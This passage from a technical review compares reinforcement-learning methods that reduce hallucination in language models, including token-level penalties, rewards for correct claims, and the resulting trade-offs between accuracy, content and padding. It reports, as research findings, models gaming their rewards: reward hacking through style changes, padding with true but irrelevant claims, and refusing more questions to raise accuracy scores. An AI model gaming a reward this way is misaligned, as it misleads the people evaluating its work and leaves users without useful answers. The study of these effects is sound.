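The first compares how much the updates vary at random. In its simplest form, with independent tokens, the variance for whole-answer GRPO grows with the answer's length $T$, while the variance for BALTO is proportional to

$$N^- + \frac{(N^-)^2}{N^+}.$$

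For the example answer, the variance is 3.09. The first term comes from the penalties and the second from the compensation, so penalty-only feedback would have a variance of 3. The theorem therefore slightly favours penalty-only feedback and can't explain why it did worse in the ablation.

A more general version of the theorem allows the tokens' contributions to be correlated. For a fixed number of wrong tokens, it guarantees less variance than GRPO when $N^- < \sqrt{T}/2$. At the pilot study's average error rate of 2.77%, this holds only for answers of up to about 325 tokens. BALTO's updates may still vary less for longer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem covers only the variation among answers with the same score and the same pattern of errors. It also leaves out PPO's limit on probability changes and the division by length. BALTO divides by the number of factual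 tokens instead of all tokens, which makes each remaining update larger.

In training on RAGTruth, BALTO made smaller updates than the whole-answer methods, with an average gradient size of 0.020 compared with 0.145 to 0.214. BALTO reached 98% faithfulness after changing about 12% of the model's parameters, while GRPO with the error-free score changed about 17% to reach 93%. These measurements suggest that precise feedback changes the model less. They compare BALTO only with methods that update every token, so they don't isolate the effect of compensation.

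The second theorem concerns the chance $p$ that an answer is error-free. With a right-or-wrong score, the average GRPO update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it shrinks towards zero when nearly every answer is faulty. BALTO's average update is proportional to $1-p$, so it is strongest in that case. If 1% of answers are error-free, the two factors are about 0.10 and 0.99. When nearly every answer is error-free, GRPO's advantage for a rare faulty answer approaches minus infinity in theory, although in a group of eight it can't go below −2.65.

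The same factor of $1-p$ applies to penalty-only feedback, which also ignores error-free answers. Both theorems therefore support using token-level feedback over a whole-answer score, but neither supports rewarding correct tokens.

### Later methods with positive and negative feedback

Three later methods from other groups also give different feedback to the correct and incorrect parts of an answer. Their papers do not repeat the BALTO ablation, but each tests a related design choice.

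*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which works with text, breaks the model's reasoning into single facts, traces each fact to its tokens, and gives those tokens a positive or negative adjustment depending on whether the evidence supports the fact. To judge how far to trust a verdict, it removes the most relevant evidence sentence and checks the fact again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on the evidence, so FARCA gives it less weight.

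Xie and colleagues tested each part of their method with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four hallucination benchmarks. Spreading the feedback over whole sentences lowered the average score from 25.36 to 24.40, and trusting every verdict fully lowered it to 24.43, so precise marking and protection against unreliable verdicts each added about a point. They report no penalty-only version and no answer lengths. Facts covered a growing share of the reasoning tokens early in training, so this mixed feedback didn't make the reasoning vaguer, but the rise could reflect either useful detail or padding.

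The other two methods train models to describe images, where a hallucination is usually an object that isn't in the picture. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each short segment of a description and uses the score directly as the advantage of the segment's tokens, much as BALTO does. A segment gets a positive score for correct objects that the description hasn't mentioned before and a smaller positive score for repeats, which discourages one kind of padding. It gets a negative score if it names any absent object, and a separate negative score if it names no objects, which discourages vague text.

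Penalising whole responses for their hallucination rate, with no reward for correct objects, lowered that rate to 4% but sharply reduced the share of real objects mentioned. Rewarding whole responses for both accuracy and coverage increased coverage but raised the hallucination rate to as much as 17%. Assigning feedback to single objects also increased both coverage and hallucinations, and training was unstable, so marking the smallest possible piece of text is not always best.

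Long and colleagues found that segment-level feedback raised coverage from 50.5% to 69.6% and lowered the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 9.4%, measured with the object labels they had created for training. On the separate AMBER benchmark, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, but the hallucination rate changed little, from 4.9% to 4.8%. In a test that counted all the facts in detailed descriptions, the untrained model averaged 41.6, compared with 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO. They report that their method kept the count at the untrained level. Their results show that positive rewards can increase content without the large rise in errors that BALTO's fixed rewards produced. But each object is easy to check against a fixed list of 160 labels, which makes rewarding correct content much simpler than in open-ended text.

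*SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a GRPO advantage for the whole description and varies its strength from token to token. The model scores its own tokens again with correct information about the image added to the prompt. Tokens that become more likely get more credit in good descriptions and a smaller penalty in bad ones.

An ablation with Qwen3-VL-4B applied token-level adjustments first only to bad descriptions, then to good ones as well. Including good descriptions lowered the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image from 6.9% to 5.8% and raised the share of real objects mentioned from 74.4% to 75.9%. Directing credit to well-supported tokens improved both accuracy and content, as it did in BALTO. The first version wasn't penalty-only, though, because good descriptions still received ordinary positive updates.

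Changing the whole-answer reward had a much larger effect on content. That reward included a factor that lowered the score of descriptions that were repetitive or had fewer than 35% as many words as the untrained model's. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed this factor, the descriptions became extremely short, even though the reward still gave credit for covering real objects. Coverage on AMBER fell from 76.2% to 58.0%, and the share of descriptions with any hallucination fell from 36.7% to 6.8%.

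## Results of methods that reward correct statements

Few studies vary the reward for correct tokens as BALTO's ablation does. Most train a model with both penalties and positive rewards, then compare it with the starting model. Answers haven't collapsed in these comparisons, but some models have answered fewer questions. The number of correct facts has risen or fallen depending on which judge supplied the rewards.

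### Rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness

An early example is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, in which Wu, Hu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small model, to answer questions from supplied passages. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 example answers, asked people to mark the errors in its output, and used those marks to train three reward models:

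- **Relevance** gives +1 to each part of a sentence that is on topic, coherent and not repetitive, and −1 to each other part. Commas and semicolons separate the parts.
- **Factuality** gives +1 to each sentence whose facts the passages support and −1 to each other sentence.
- **Completeness** gives the whole answer one score, which is higher when less information is missing.

PPO then trained the model on the weighted sum of these rewards. In the table below, relevance is the percentage of parts that the relevance reward model accepted, and factuality is the percentage of sentences that the factuality reward model accepted. The results are averages over three runs.

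| Rewards in training | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 96.7 | 51.4 | 73.5 | 0.065 |
| All three | 101.8 | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.266 |
| All but relevance | 179.3 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.742 |
| All but factuality | 78.1 | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.177 |
| All but completeness | 93.9 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.123 |

The run without the completeness reward is the closest test of removing a compensating reward. Its answers were 8% shorter than with all three rewards and 3% shorter than before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found them concise and factual but missing some relevant information. The loss was mild, and the completeness score stayed above its starting value. But the other two rewards still gave +1 for every good segment, so the run doesn't show what penalties alone would have done.

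The factuality reward made answers longer because most sentences earned it. The fine-tuned model's sentences passed 73.5% of the time, for an average reward of +0.47 per sentence before weighting. The relevance reward averaged only about +0.03 per part, so a typical extra clause earned almost nothing from it. Without the relevance reward, little discouraged extra text, and answers became 76% longer as the model copied large amounts from the passages. These answers overlapped less with the reference answers, but their completeness score rose sharply, so the padding would not have been detectable from that score alone.

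Changing the weight of the relevance reward had a similar but smaller effect. At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average answer lengths were 74.9, 98.7 and 109.6. For a question about when France joined the American Revolution, the shortest answer described French aid and the 1778 alliance. The middle answer added that Britain declared war on France that March, and the longest also named the treaties France had signed.

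The longest answers also had the highest share of sentences without factual errors, 86.0% compared with 76.0% for the shortest. This may not mean the model answered the questions better. Wu and colleagues observed that over 80% of the factual errors people marked were in direct answers, not in background information. Copying more background from the passages can therefore raise the share of error-free sentences even if the direct answer stays wrong.

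Human reviewers compared the version trained with all three rewards to the fine-tuned model on 200 test questions. They judged its answers more complete in 23.0% of cases and less complete in 11.5%, with ties in the rest. They also found fewer factual errors in its answers. Combining penalties with positive rewards can therefore improve accuracy without removing content, at least when a supplied passage contains the answer.

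### How RLFH calculates its rewards

RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination) applies the same idea to questions that a model must answer from memory. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) first tested it on the open model Vicuna-7B in *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. A 2025 version of the paper uses Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each model evaluates its own answers during training.

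After the model writes an answer, the judge splits it into sentences and lists the claims in each one. It compares each claim with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and labels the claim correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. "Vague" means the judge can't tell from the passages whether the claim is true. The judge also rates how informative each claim is, from 5 for a claim that answers the question to 1 for a useless one.

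A table of values, $f$, converts the truth label into a number, and another, $g$, does the same for the informativeness rating. With the 2025 settings, the truth reward for a claim is

$$r_{\text{truth}} = f(\text{truth label}) \times |g(\text{rating})|.$$

The software assigns this reward to the claim's last token. Each sentence also earns an informativeness reward based on the sum of $g$ over its claims:

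$$r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\,\log\!\Big(1 + \max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum g(\text{rating})\big)\Big).$$

PPO then trains the model to raise the total. Because PPO takes later rewards into account, the stopping argument applies to RLFH but not to BALTO. The penalties are several times as large as the rewards for correct claims.

| Truth label | Value for Qwen2.5-7B | Value for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
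| Correct | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Correct but hedged | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Vague | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Wrong but hedged | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −1.7 | −2.2 |

For both models, hedging lowers the reward by 0.1 if the claim is right and raises it by 0.2 if the claim is wrong. Hedging therefore raises the expected reward when the chance of error is above one in three. The actual incentive may have been weaker, because the published prompt for checking claims has only the labels "correct", "vague" and "wrong", and its worked example labels the statement that a magazine was "likely started first" as correct. If training used this prompt unchanged, a hedged claim received the same truth reward as a confident one.

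Wen and colleagues write that the informativeness reward stops the model from refusing most questions or giving only brief answers. It may do this by making less certain claims worth stating. For Qwen, a claim rated 5 has a $g$ value of 1.25, so its truth reward is 0.56 if correct and −2.13 if wrong. With that reward alone, the claim is worth stating only if its chance of error is below 21%. The informativeness reward adds 0.97 if the claim has a sentence to itself, whether it is true or false, because the rating measures only helpfulness. This raises the limit to 57%. For Llama, the limit is 8% without the informativeness reward and 41% with it.

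The logarithm reduces the gain from packing more claims into one sentence. A second claim rated 5 in the same sentence is worth adding only if its chance of error is below 41%, and a third only below 35%. But the reward is calculated separately for each sentence, so two claims rated 5 earn an informativeness reward of 1.95 in separate sentences and 1.50 in one. The formula therefore discourages crowded sentences but not long answers. The ratings guard more directly against padding, because a true claim rated 1 has a negative $g$ value, and a sentence containing only that claim loses reward overall.

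### More conservative answers

Qwen2.5-7B became more conservative when trained with RLFH, even though the method rewards correct statements. On FActScore's biography task, its average number of correct facts fell from 20.9 to 17.5, and its average number of errors fell from 23.1 to 15.5. The share of questions it answered fell from 73% to 59%.

If those averages cover only answered questions, as FActScore's do, the loss per question asked is larger. Multiplying them by the response rate gives about 15.3 correct facts per question before training and 10.3 afterwards, a fall of about a third. Errors per question fell by nearly half, from 16.9 to 9.1. The model thus became more accurate by making fewer claims, both correct and incorrect.

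The reward values roughly predict this result. Before training, more than half of the facts in Qwen's biographies counted as errors, which is close to the 57% limit for a claim in its own sentence and above the 41% limit for a second claim. Even with the informativeness reward, Qwen would have raised its total reward by leaving out many of its least certain claims. The comparison is rough because the judge's labels can differ from FActScore's, and because a vague claim carries a smaller penalty than a wrong one.

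Vicuna-7B changed differently, answering fewer questions but giving more correct facts per answer. On biographies, its response rate fell from 83.0% to 69.2%, while its correct facts per answer rose from 15.7 to 18.1 and its errors fell from 27.7 to 19.2. Counting refusals as zero, its correct facts per question fell slightly, from 13.1 to 12.5. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, its response rate fell from 91.0% to 64.5%, but correct facts per question rose from 6.8 to 8.4 because the model stated much more when it answered. Errors per question fell from 5.8 to 5.4.

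Some of the apparent refusals may be hedged answers. Wen and colleagues point out that FActScore detects refusals by matching characteristic words, and that their trained model often expressed uncertainty while still giving information. In a separate test on 5,000 HotpotQA questions, which used their own judge to identify refusals, the model mostly refused questions it had answered badly before training. It also made fewer claims where its accuracy was low and more where it was high. Much of its caution was therefore selective, which is more useful than a general reluctance to answer.

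Wen and colleagues also varied where they applied the feedback. With Vicuna on HotpotQA, combining the feedback into one reward for the whole answer gave 7.2 correct facts per answer and a response rate of 86.7%. Rewards at the end of each sentence gave 11.2 correct facts and a response rate of 71.5%, and rewards for each claim gave 13.1 and 64.5%. Finer feedback thus produced more detailed answers to fewer questions. All three versions included positive rewards, so the comparison tests the placement of the feedback but not whether positive rewards are needed to offset penalties.

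### Differences between judges

The same reward formula can lengthen or shorten answers depending on which model acts as judge. Wen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with six judges and tested the resulting models on HotpotQA.

| Judge during training | Correct facts | Errors | Response rate (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.4 | 6.3 | 91.0 | 56.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.2 | 2.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
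| Falcon-30B | 5.1 | 3.2 | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama2-70B | 9.3 | 4.7 | 78.1 | 67.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 9.4 | 4.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 |
| Mixtral | 13.1 | 8.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |

Every judge raised FActScore and lowered the response rate, but three reduced the number of correct facts per answer and three increased it. The smallest judge produced the highest FActScore and the fewest facts, and the authors acknowledge that this gain in accuracy made the answers less helpful. They note that the judges differ in how finely they divide an answer into claims, how generously they rate informativeness and how well they check facts. Judge size doesn't explain the pattern, and GPT-4 isn't directly comparable because the authors had it do all the steps in one prompt to save money.

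The difference was even larger with Llama-3.1-8B in the 2025 version. The model's correct facts fell only from 17.65 to 17.30 when it judged itself, but to 5.70 when an outside model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, was the judge. An informativeness reward therefore doesn't by itself prevent a large loss of content. The outside judge may have labeled many true claims as vague or wrong, which would make every claim riskier, or given low ratings, which would shrink the reward that offsets this risk. The published totals don't show which happened.

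### Attributing changes to the positive reward

Wen and colleagues report no run without the informativeness reward, even in the appendix, so their results can't show that the reward prevented refusals or very short answers. The model might have collapsed without it, or the smaller truth rewards and the KL penalty might have been enough to keep it answering. Qwen's more conservative behaviour also doesn't show that the reward failed, because the loss of informativeness might have been much worse without it.

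Comparing a model before and after training measures the combined effect of the penalties, the positive rewards, the judge's mistakes and the rest of the training procedure. To isolate the effect of the informativeness reward, researchers would need a run that sets it to zero and keeps everything else the same. Correct claims would still earn the truth reward in that run, so testing penalty-only feedback would require another run with that reward removed too.

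Training in several stages makes attribution harder still. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, which teaches Llama-3.1-8B to list its claims, with a confidence estimate for each, before writing the final answer. On biographies, the share of claims that were correct rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9% for the final one. Only the last of the four training stages rewarded factual accuracy claim by claim, and it added 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from the third stage, which used DPO to match the model's stated confidence to its accuracy. Comparing only the original and final models could easily lead a reader to credit the factuality reward with the whole improvement.

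### Changing the cost of each claim

Liu and Wang also varied a single number that controls the balance between positive rewards and penalties. If an answer has $N$ claims, and $z_k$ is 1 when claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward in the last stage is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon).$$

The reward subtracts $\epsilon$ for each claim and adds 1 if the claim is correct. At the chosen value of $\epsilon = 0.6$, a correct claim adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of error is below 40%. At $\epsilon = 1$, correct claims add nothing, so the reward is penalty-only.

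One experiment varied $\epsilon$, the penalty per claim, and measured accuracy and recall on a benchmark that supplies a list of reference claims for each question. The best combination of the two came at $\epsilon = 0.6$. At $\epsilon = 1$, the model became conservative and its recall fell. This is more direct evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the runs differ only in the penalty. Recall also measures missing content against an external list, rather than inferring it from the number of claims.

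This feedback is penalty-only in its rewards but not in its GRPO advantages, which apply to every token that states a claim, right or wrong. The result supports the argument that reward totals made up only of penalties favour saying less, but it doesn't test penalties on individual wrong tokens.

Another part of the reward may have contributed to the loss. An answer that breaks the required format, or scores too low on relevance or two other checks, gets a total reward of −1. At $\epsilon = 1$, such an answer scores higher than a well-formed one with two or more wrong claims. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, a well-formed answer with 16 correct claims and four wrong ones scores +4, so there is much less incentive to violate these requirements.

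Rewarding correct claims without a penalty per claim encourages padding. A correct claim would earn 1 and a wrong one would lose nothing, so Liu and Wang warn that the model would produce too many claims, including many bad ones. Their method also lets users adjust the trade-off between accuracy and recall without retraining by removing claims below a chosen confidence level, provided that the confidence estimates are reliable. When Liu and Wang instead trained accuracy and confidence with one combined reward, about 95% of the model's confidence scores were above 0.9.

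### Reversing the advantage for single reasoning steps

FSPO, or Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization, gives correct reasoning steps positive feedback even when the final answer is wrong. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduced it for models that reason at length before giving a short answer. FSPO treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. A checker compares the step with evidence from Wikipedia and gives it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Remarks such as "Wait" usually get 0.

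A response's reward is the average of its step labels, plus 1 if its final answer is correct. GRPO turns this total into one advantage for the response, and FSPO then reverses the sign for tokens in steps whose label disagrees with it. For example, if a good response has an advantage of +0.8, tokens in its incorrect steps would receive −0.8. If a bad response has an advantage of −0.8, tokens in its correct steps would receive +0.8.

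| Response | Supported step | Neutral step | Contradicted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+0.8) | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Bad (−0.8) | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Supported steps always receive a positive advantage and contradicted steps a negative one, unless the response's advantage is zero. As with the fixed rewards in BALTO's ablation, the positive advantage per token doesn't shrink when a response contains more correct steps, which could favour unnecessary but true steps. Using the average step label in the total reward, rather than the sum, and dividing the update by the response's length both limit this incentive.

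Li and Ng found that average response length during training was similar for FSPO and ordinary GRPO, while FSPO's factuality score was significantly higher. Penalising contradicted steps inside good responses therefore didn't shorten responses relative to GRPO. But the length measure includes all of the reasoning, and neither measure shows whether the responses contained more useful facts, more filler or more hedging.

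The FSPO experiments also tested the effect of the sign reversal by comparing FSPO with a version of GRPO that had the same total reward but no reversal. FSPO was more accurate on mathematics problems and on HaluEval-QA, which tests whether a model can judge which of two answers is correct. This comparison isolates the effect of the reversal better than comparing a model before and after training. However, the reversal combines two changes: it rewards supported steps in bad responses and penalises contradicted steps in good ones. Testing a version with only the penalties would show whether rewarding the supported steps matters.

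FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HaluEval-QA from 48.0% to 83.0% and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 38.2% to 58.4%. Much of this gain could come from the rest of the training, which included about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. The starting model also had no instruction tuning, so some of the gain may come from learning to follow the test format. Neither score measures how much relevant information a response contains.

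A later test by Xie and colleagues, who developed FARCA, was less favourable to FSPO. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models with FSPO and with ordinary GRPO, which uses no factual feedback, on the same kind of mixed data. FSPO scored lower than GRPO in seven of eight comparisons on hallucination benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, FSPO reached 35.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 30.4% for the untrained model and 42.6% for GRPO. FSPO would have looked successful if it had been compared only with the untrained model.

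Xie and colleagues suggest that FSPO suffers because one label covers a whole step, even when the step contains both correct and false facts. FARCA instead blends two advantages for each fact. If the response's advantage is $A$, the checker's score for the fact is $r$ (from −1 to 1) and the estimated reliability of that score is $w$, the fact gets

$$(1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

During training, the feedback reversed the sign of the advantage for 10.7% of the facts. A correct fact in a bad response therefore doesn't always get a positive advantage, whereas FSPO would always give it one. For example, with $A = -0.8$, $r = 1$ and $w = 0.4$, its advantage is −0.16, so the feedback only weakens the penalty.

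## Experiments that reward the answer as a whole

Several research groups have trained models with one score per answer and varied what that score rewards. A score that depends only on errors creates the same incentive as penalty-only feedback. But the update applies the score to every token, and under GRPO, which most of these studies use, some answers get positive advantages. The experiments therefore support the claim about token-level penalties only by analogy.

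### Scores that depend only on accuracy

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to describe financial data from retrieved documents. In their method, RLFKV, an answer with $n$ wrong knowledge units earns a faithfulness reward of

$$e^{-\eta \min(n,\,\gamma)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly the reward falls and $\gamma$ caps the number of errors that count. An answer without errors earns 1, however little it contains. The full method averages this with the informativeness reward described earlier, which requires at least as many units as in the untrained model's answer.

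Yin and colleagues tested the models on FDD, which has 1,461 questions about stocks, and FDD-ANT, which has 2,000 questions about stocks, funds and economic indicators. Each cell gives the faithfulness score, then the average number of knowledge units.

| Model and rewards | FDD | FDD-ANT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 86.5 / 13.4 | 90.2 / 10.8 |
| Qwen3, faithfulness only | 89.0 / 12.0 | 91.9 / 11.2 |
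| Qwen3, both rewards | 89.5 / 13.5 | 93.3 / 12.3 |
| Llama, untrained | 80.0 / 11.4 | 80.5 / 6.5 |
| Llama, faithfulness only | 83.2 / 10.3 | 81.4 / 7.0 |
| Llama, both rewards | 83.6 / 11.7 | 82.1 / 8.1 |

After training with the faithfulness reward alone, both models gave about 10% fewer units on FDD than before, but slightly more on FDD-ANT. One likely reason there wasn't a larger drop is that the untrained models already made few serious errors, so omitting facts gained them little. The definition of a unit may also have limited the drop. Yin and colleagues treat a statement without its date as invalid, so a model couldn't avoid errors by being vague about dates, although it could still leave out the whole statement. Missing dates made up 55% of the remaining errors on FDD-ANT.

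In the introduction to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues write that a model rewarded only for precision learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers. But in their published ablation of this reward with Llama-3.1-8B, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, averaged over six benchmarks, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The total number of claims fell by 12% because the drop in unsupported claims was larger than the rise in supported ones.

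The introduction may refer to earlier experiments with a different formula. In the ablation, the precision reward was the number of supported claims divided by the total plus one. The added 1 avoids division by zero, but a single correct claim then scores only 0.5, while twenty score 0.95. Adding a claim to an error-free answer with $n$ claims raises the expected reward if the chance that the claim is wrong is below $1/(n+1)$. This "precision only" formula therefore slightly rewards correct content, especially in short answers.

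An earlier stage of the same training did reduce content. Before using GRPO, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned the model on the most precise answer to each. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. That stage also taught the model to reason before answering, so selection for precision may not explain the whole loss.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the largest loss from an accuracy reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces their method, KLCF. A second model scores each claim's truthfulness between 0 and 1, and the answer's reward is the average score, regardless of the number of claims. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with this as the only factual reward, alongside a small reward for general quality and penalties for bad formatting and excessive length. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia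 articles, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, while recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. Their recall target was 32 facts, so if no answer exceeded it, the number of supported claims per answer fell from about 21 to 12.

On two other benchmarks, LongFact and Factory, recall rose slightly under the same reward, so the trained model's answers contained at least as many supported claims as the original model's. But GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in only 36.8% of comparisons on LongFact and 15.3% on Factory.

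### All-or-nothing scores

Some methods give credit only when every claim in an answer is correct. This scoring rule favoured short answers most strongly in the earlier comparison. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, combines such a score with a penalty for low information density. An error-free answer scores 1. A judge model then deducts 0.2 if the answer covers only the essentials, 0.1 if it adds some relevant information, and nothing if it is rich and comprehensive.

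The density penalty is small compared with the reward lost for an error. A bare answer that is certain to be correct gets a reward of 0.8, so a rich answer is the better choice only if it has more than an 80% chance of containing no errors. If the extra detail consists of ten claims with independent errors, each claim must have less than about a 2.2% chance of being wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. They report the average number of claims per answer and the share that were correct. The table shows the product of the two, which is the average number of correct claims per answer, followed by the number of wrong or unsupported ones.

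| Model | Facts Grounding | FActScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, untrained | 12.1 / 2.1 | 3.8 / 15.9 | 19.7 / 3.6 |
| MiMo, trained | 5.1 / 0.3 | 3.1 / 8.2 | 14.5 / 1.4 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 7.1 / 1.4 | 4.8 / 11.8 | 20.3 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3, trained | 3.9 / 0.3 | 6.1 / 1.9 | 14.3 / 0.4 |

On Facts Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, MiMo's answers lost an average of seven correct claims and fewer than two wrong ones. On LongFact, Qwen3's answers lost six correct claims and two wrong ones. These losses of correct claims were much larger than in Yin and colleagues' experiment, despite the density penalty. Only Qwen3's biographies for FActScore ended up with both more correct claims and fewer wrong ones, probably because most of their claims had been wrong to begin with.

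Response-level accuracy hides much of this change. Wang and colleagues count a refusal as correct because it contains no false claims. On FActScore, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but when they read the answers, they found that the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. Refusals could account for most of the gain.

An all-or-nothing score doesn't always have this effect. Chen, Asai and colleagues scored each answer 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3-8B on this score cut the share of incorrect claims in its long answers by 39%, and the model still made nearly as many correct claims as before.

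Two differences could explain the better result. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL penalty and early stopping to limit how much their model changed, whereas Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues' checker also rejects any sentence without clear support, so an answer can lose its whole reward over one obscure but true fact. Chen, Asai and colleagues' checker looks only for contradictions and would accept that fact. No experiment tested the two differences separately.

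Chen, Asai and colleagues tested general answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares responses to everyday instructions, but they did not measure padding directly. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with a reward based on the share of supported claims. They attribute the larger fall to reward hacking, since a graded reward can give partial credit for changes of style.

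Other groups disagree about whether graded scores are worse. Yin and colleagues found that their graded reward gave consistently higher faithfulness than a right-or-wrong version, while Wang and colleagues found only a marginal difference. The choice between graded and right-or-wrong scores probably matters less than what the checker counts as an error and how far the model can move from its starting point during training.

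### Rewards for the amount of content

The simplest way to preserve content is to reward the number of claims. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the informativeness reward added 1.1 to 1.5 units per answer compared with the faithfulness reward alone. Faithfulness was also 0.4 to 1.4 points higher, but they report only one result per version, so differences this small could be chance. On FDD, both models ended close to their original counts, as expected, since the reward doesn't increase above that level.

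On FDD-ANT, Llama went from 6.5 units to 8.1. Yin and colleagues didn't measure padding or relevance, so the additional figures could be useful detail or numbers the question didn't call for. The reward also counts false units towards the threshold, so only the faithfulness reward discourages them.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested a claim-count reward as a baseline for their method. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model already fine-tuned to reason, and used FActScore as the factual reward. Adding the claim count raised recall on LongFact from 40.6% to 65.2%, while precision fell only from 78.0% to 75.7%. On LongWiki, recall rose from 47.2% to 61.6%, but precision fell from 64.7% to 56.8%.

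On LongFact, the judge preferred the count-rewarded model to its starting point in 70.3% of comparisons, compared with 29.6% for the model trained without the count reward. The judge was instructed to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, and a long answer full of true but unnecessary statements could do well on both, so these comparisons don't test for padding.

Wang and colleagues had less success. They replaced the density penalty with the ratio of the number of claims in an answer to the number in the untrained model's answer. The number of claims rose late in training, but this remedy had the lowest accuracy of the three they compared on every one of the three long-form benchmarks. They conclude that the choice depends on whether an application needs accuracy or detail more. They did not measure how many of the added claims were irrelevant.

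### Padding and relevance

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on padding because they rewarded detail and relevance separately. The detail reward is the logarithmic term described earlier. The relevance reward is a bonus given when a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. Llama-3.1-8B was the judge during training, and GPT-4o decided the final win rates. In the table, the number beside each reward is its weight.

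| Rewards | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, detail at 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, detail at 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

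Adding the detail reward to the precision reward increased the number of supported claims by more than a quarter and also raised precision. But the win rate fell to 36.9%, and when Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found general, true statements with little bearing on the question. Neither precision nor the number of supported claims reveals this padding.

Rewarding relevance instead of detail raised the win rate to 54.4%. The model still made 23% more supported claims than before training, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so their final reward contains no detail term. Including all three terms produced more claims but slightly lowered the win rate, and multiplying the weight on detail by ten brought it back below 50%.

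Win rates ranged from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on the hardest questions in Factory. There was no human evaluation, and a judge can rate fluent detail as useful when it isn't. Still, using a different and stronger judge for testing makes it less likely that the model had merely learned what the training judge scored highly.

Their comparison with DPO shows that a model can improve in precision and supported claims and still have a low win rate. They built preference pairs from answers of similar length so that the model couldn't improve by writing less. DPO reached 67.8% precision with 25.7 supported claims, both above the untrained model and not far from the final GRPO model, but its win rate was 37.8%.

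A reward for relevance doesn't necessarily add detail. In the ablation, the relevance reward slightly reduced the number of supported claims compared with rewarding precision alone. Wang and colleagues tried a similar reward, in which a judge compared the new answer with the untrained model's and was supposed to consider only information density, not accuracy. This reward didn't increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge still preferred the shorter answers because the untrained model's longer ones contained so many errors.

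Wang and colleagues' density penalty may discourage some padding as well as excessive brevity. Under the published prompt, the judge gives the top mark to a complete, clear and concise explanation, and a lower mark to an overly verbose answer. But they report no separate measure of relevance, so it is unknown whether the penalty prevented padding.

### A checklist of expected facts

KLCF rewards particular facts rather than the total number of facts. For each training question, Li, Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers from the model before this training, extracted their claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims and removed duplicates and unimportant ones. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced an average of 38 true claims per question to a checklist of about 11.

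If an answer states $C$ checklist facts correctly, contradicts $D$ and leaves out $M$, its checklist rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+D+M}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

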